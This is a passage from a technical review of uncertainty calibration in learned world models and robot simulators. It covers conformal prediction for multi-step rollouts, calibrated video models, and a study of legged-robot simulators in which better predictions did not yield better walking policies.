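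A guarantee for the whole rollout must keep the real system inside all 100 intervals at once with, say, 90% probability. The simplest approach is to divide the 10% risk equally among the steps (a Bonferroni correction). Each interval then needs 99.9% coverage and at least 999 calibration trajectories. This makes the intervals wider than necessary, because a rollout that is wrong at step 99 is usually wrong at step 100 too. *TRACE-CRC* (2026), a paper on forecasting radio channels, describes a method called CopulaCPTS that gets narrower regions by learning how the scores at different horizons depend on each other.

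The method in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) needs calibration data for only one step. It extends the one-step interval to longer horizons with a Lipschitz bound like the one for compounding error. The resulting intervals can be much wider than necessary. In the random walk, where L = 1, a one-step interval of ±0.02 grows to ±2 after 100 steps, although ±0.2 would contain 95% of the real system's outcomes.

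All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution. The steps of one trajectory are not exchangeable because each depends on the one before, but whole trajectories can be if the same policy produced them all under the same conditions. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) notes that existing multi-step methods often assume exchangeability and fail when conditions change over time. The calibrated Gaussian dynamics model in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) relies on the same assumption.

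Reinforcement learning breaks the assumption because the agent keeps changing its policy. If a robot walked slowly during calibration and then learns to run, the old scores are a poor guide to the new errors. Using the intervals can also invalidate them. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing the safety margins changes the control policy, which may change the errors that the margins were based on.

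One remedy gives more weight to calibration trajectories that the new policy would be likely to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies this to policy optimisation, and notes that the weights are hard to compute when there are many variables. Long rollouts add to the difficulty because the weights compound at each step. If the new policy chooses each recorded action with 5% higher probability than the old one, the weight of a 100-step trajectory is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 130. A few trajectories then dominate, which makes the effective calibration set very small.

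Another remedy widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them after each success, which keeps coverage right in the long run. It needs the real outcome each time, which is available while a robot is running but not during an imagined rollout.

### Calibrated video models

Some recent models predict camera images instead of a robot's physical state. Each may have billions of parameters, so an ensemble of them would take far too much computation. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small extra network to estimate confidence from the video model's internal signals. For each small piece of the compressed video, the network outputs the probability that the error is below a chosen limit. They trained it with a proper scoring rule, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the error was below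 the limit, 0 if not).

On recordings of a robot arm, the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies well on average, but confidence correlated only weakly with the size of the error (−0.17 and −0.37 for two versions of the network). This is probably because most pieces of the video have very small errors, so a network can be well calibrated overall without distinguishing much among them. In RWM-U, by contrast, disagreement ranks errors well but badly understates their size.

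Mei and colleagues also tested 50 trajectories on a real robot with changed lighting, unfamiliar objects and other differences from the training data. In the examples they show, the uncertain regions lined up with visible mistakes, although the theoretical guarantee covers only data like the training data. They warn that in long videos, a model with a short memory may lose track of which regions were uncertain. They did not report how calibration changes with the horizon.

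A video model should also reproduce the randomness of the world. *CaliBench* (2026) tested six leading models on nine scenes with random outcomes, such as a roulette wheel. It generated 32 videos per scene from each model and compared the outcomes with the correct probabilities. The models concentrated on a few outcomes instead of covering the full range. A robot that planned with such a model would be too sure of what happens next, whereas TS1 rollouts from an ensemble make the world look noisier than it is.

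### Whether calibration matters for control

A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward only needs to rank the actions correctly. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may be good enough for this. The penalties in MOPO, MOBILE and MOMBO also worked well on many tasks, although they covered the true error in fewer than half of the cases. More generally, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a model's safety can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone, because an error becomes dangerous only through the decisions it leads to.

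Singh's second study, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, followed this chain to the end. Singh trained policies inside 33 learned simulators of the ANYmal D robot and tested them in a physics model built by hand, in which the policy released by Li and colleagues fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Better predictions did not lead to better walking:

- Policies trained in three rebuilt simulators had higher imagined returns than one trained in the released model, but fell in every test episode.
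- A simulator trained from scratch on 6 million transitions predicted the test physics better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Li and colleagues' policy fell in 39% of episodes inside it, and never inside the released model.
- Singh trained 18 copies of the released model a little further on data from the test physics. All 18 predicted better at 1 and 8 steps, but 13 of them gave policies that failed to walk.

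Eight simulators in total gave walking policies, and all of them were the released model or lightly modified copies of it.

Part of the explanation is that the recorded data contain no falls. The three rebuilt simulators almost never predicted one, even for policies that fell every time in the test. The policies also moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than Li and colleagues' policy did. A calibration test on the recorded data can't detect this, because the data include none of those states.

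The size of the uncertainty estimate mattered too. The heads disagreed by 0.46 on average while Li and colleagues' policy walked in the released model, but by 1.08 to 2.04 in the simulators trained from scratch. With the same penalty weight, the penalty in one of these simulators exceeded the reward a policy could get by walking. Over 2,000 updates, the policy learned to end its imagined episodes early, and their average length fell from 228 steps to 1. Singh traced part of this failure to mistakes in training those simulators, but a penalty weight that works for one ensemble can't be copied to another whose disagreement has a different scale.

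The disagreement was still useful for choosing between simulators. Singh ran Li and colleagues' policy inside the released model and its 18 copies, and ranked them by how much the heads disagreed. This ranking had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the order of the walking results, while ranking by error at 8 steps partly reversed that order. This may only reflect how far each copy had moved from the original, since every copy came from the same model. The registered main tests, which compared other checks, were inconclusive.

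Disagreement was a poor trigger for resets during a rollout. Singh reset the simulated robot to its true state whenever the rescaled disagreement became high, but resetting it equally often on a fixed schedule gave lower errors. A signal can therefore rank errors well across many rollouts and still fail to identify the best time to intervene within a single rollout.

These results all come from one robot with one gait, an unofficial physics model and policies trained for far less time than usual. Singh never trained a policy with a calibrated penalty, but lists that experiment as future work, with separate ensemble members, separate rollouts and one scale per horizon. It would directly test whether better calibration affects how well the robot walks.
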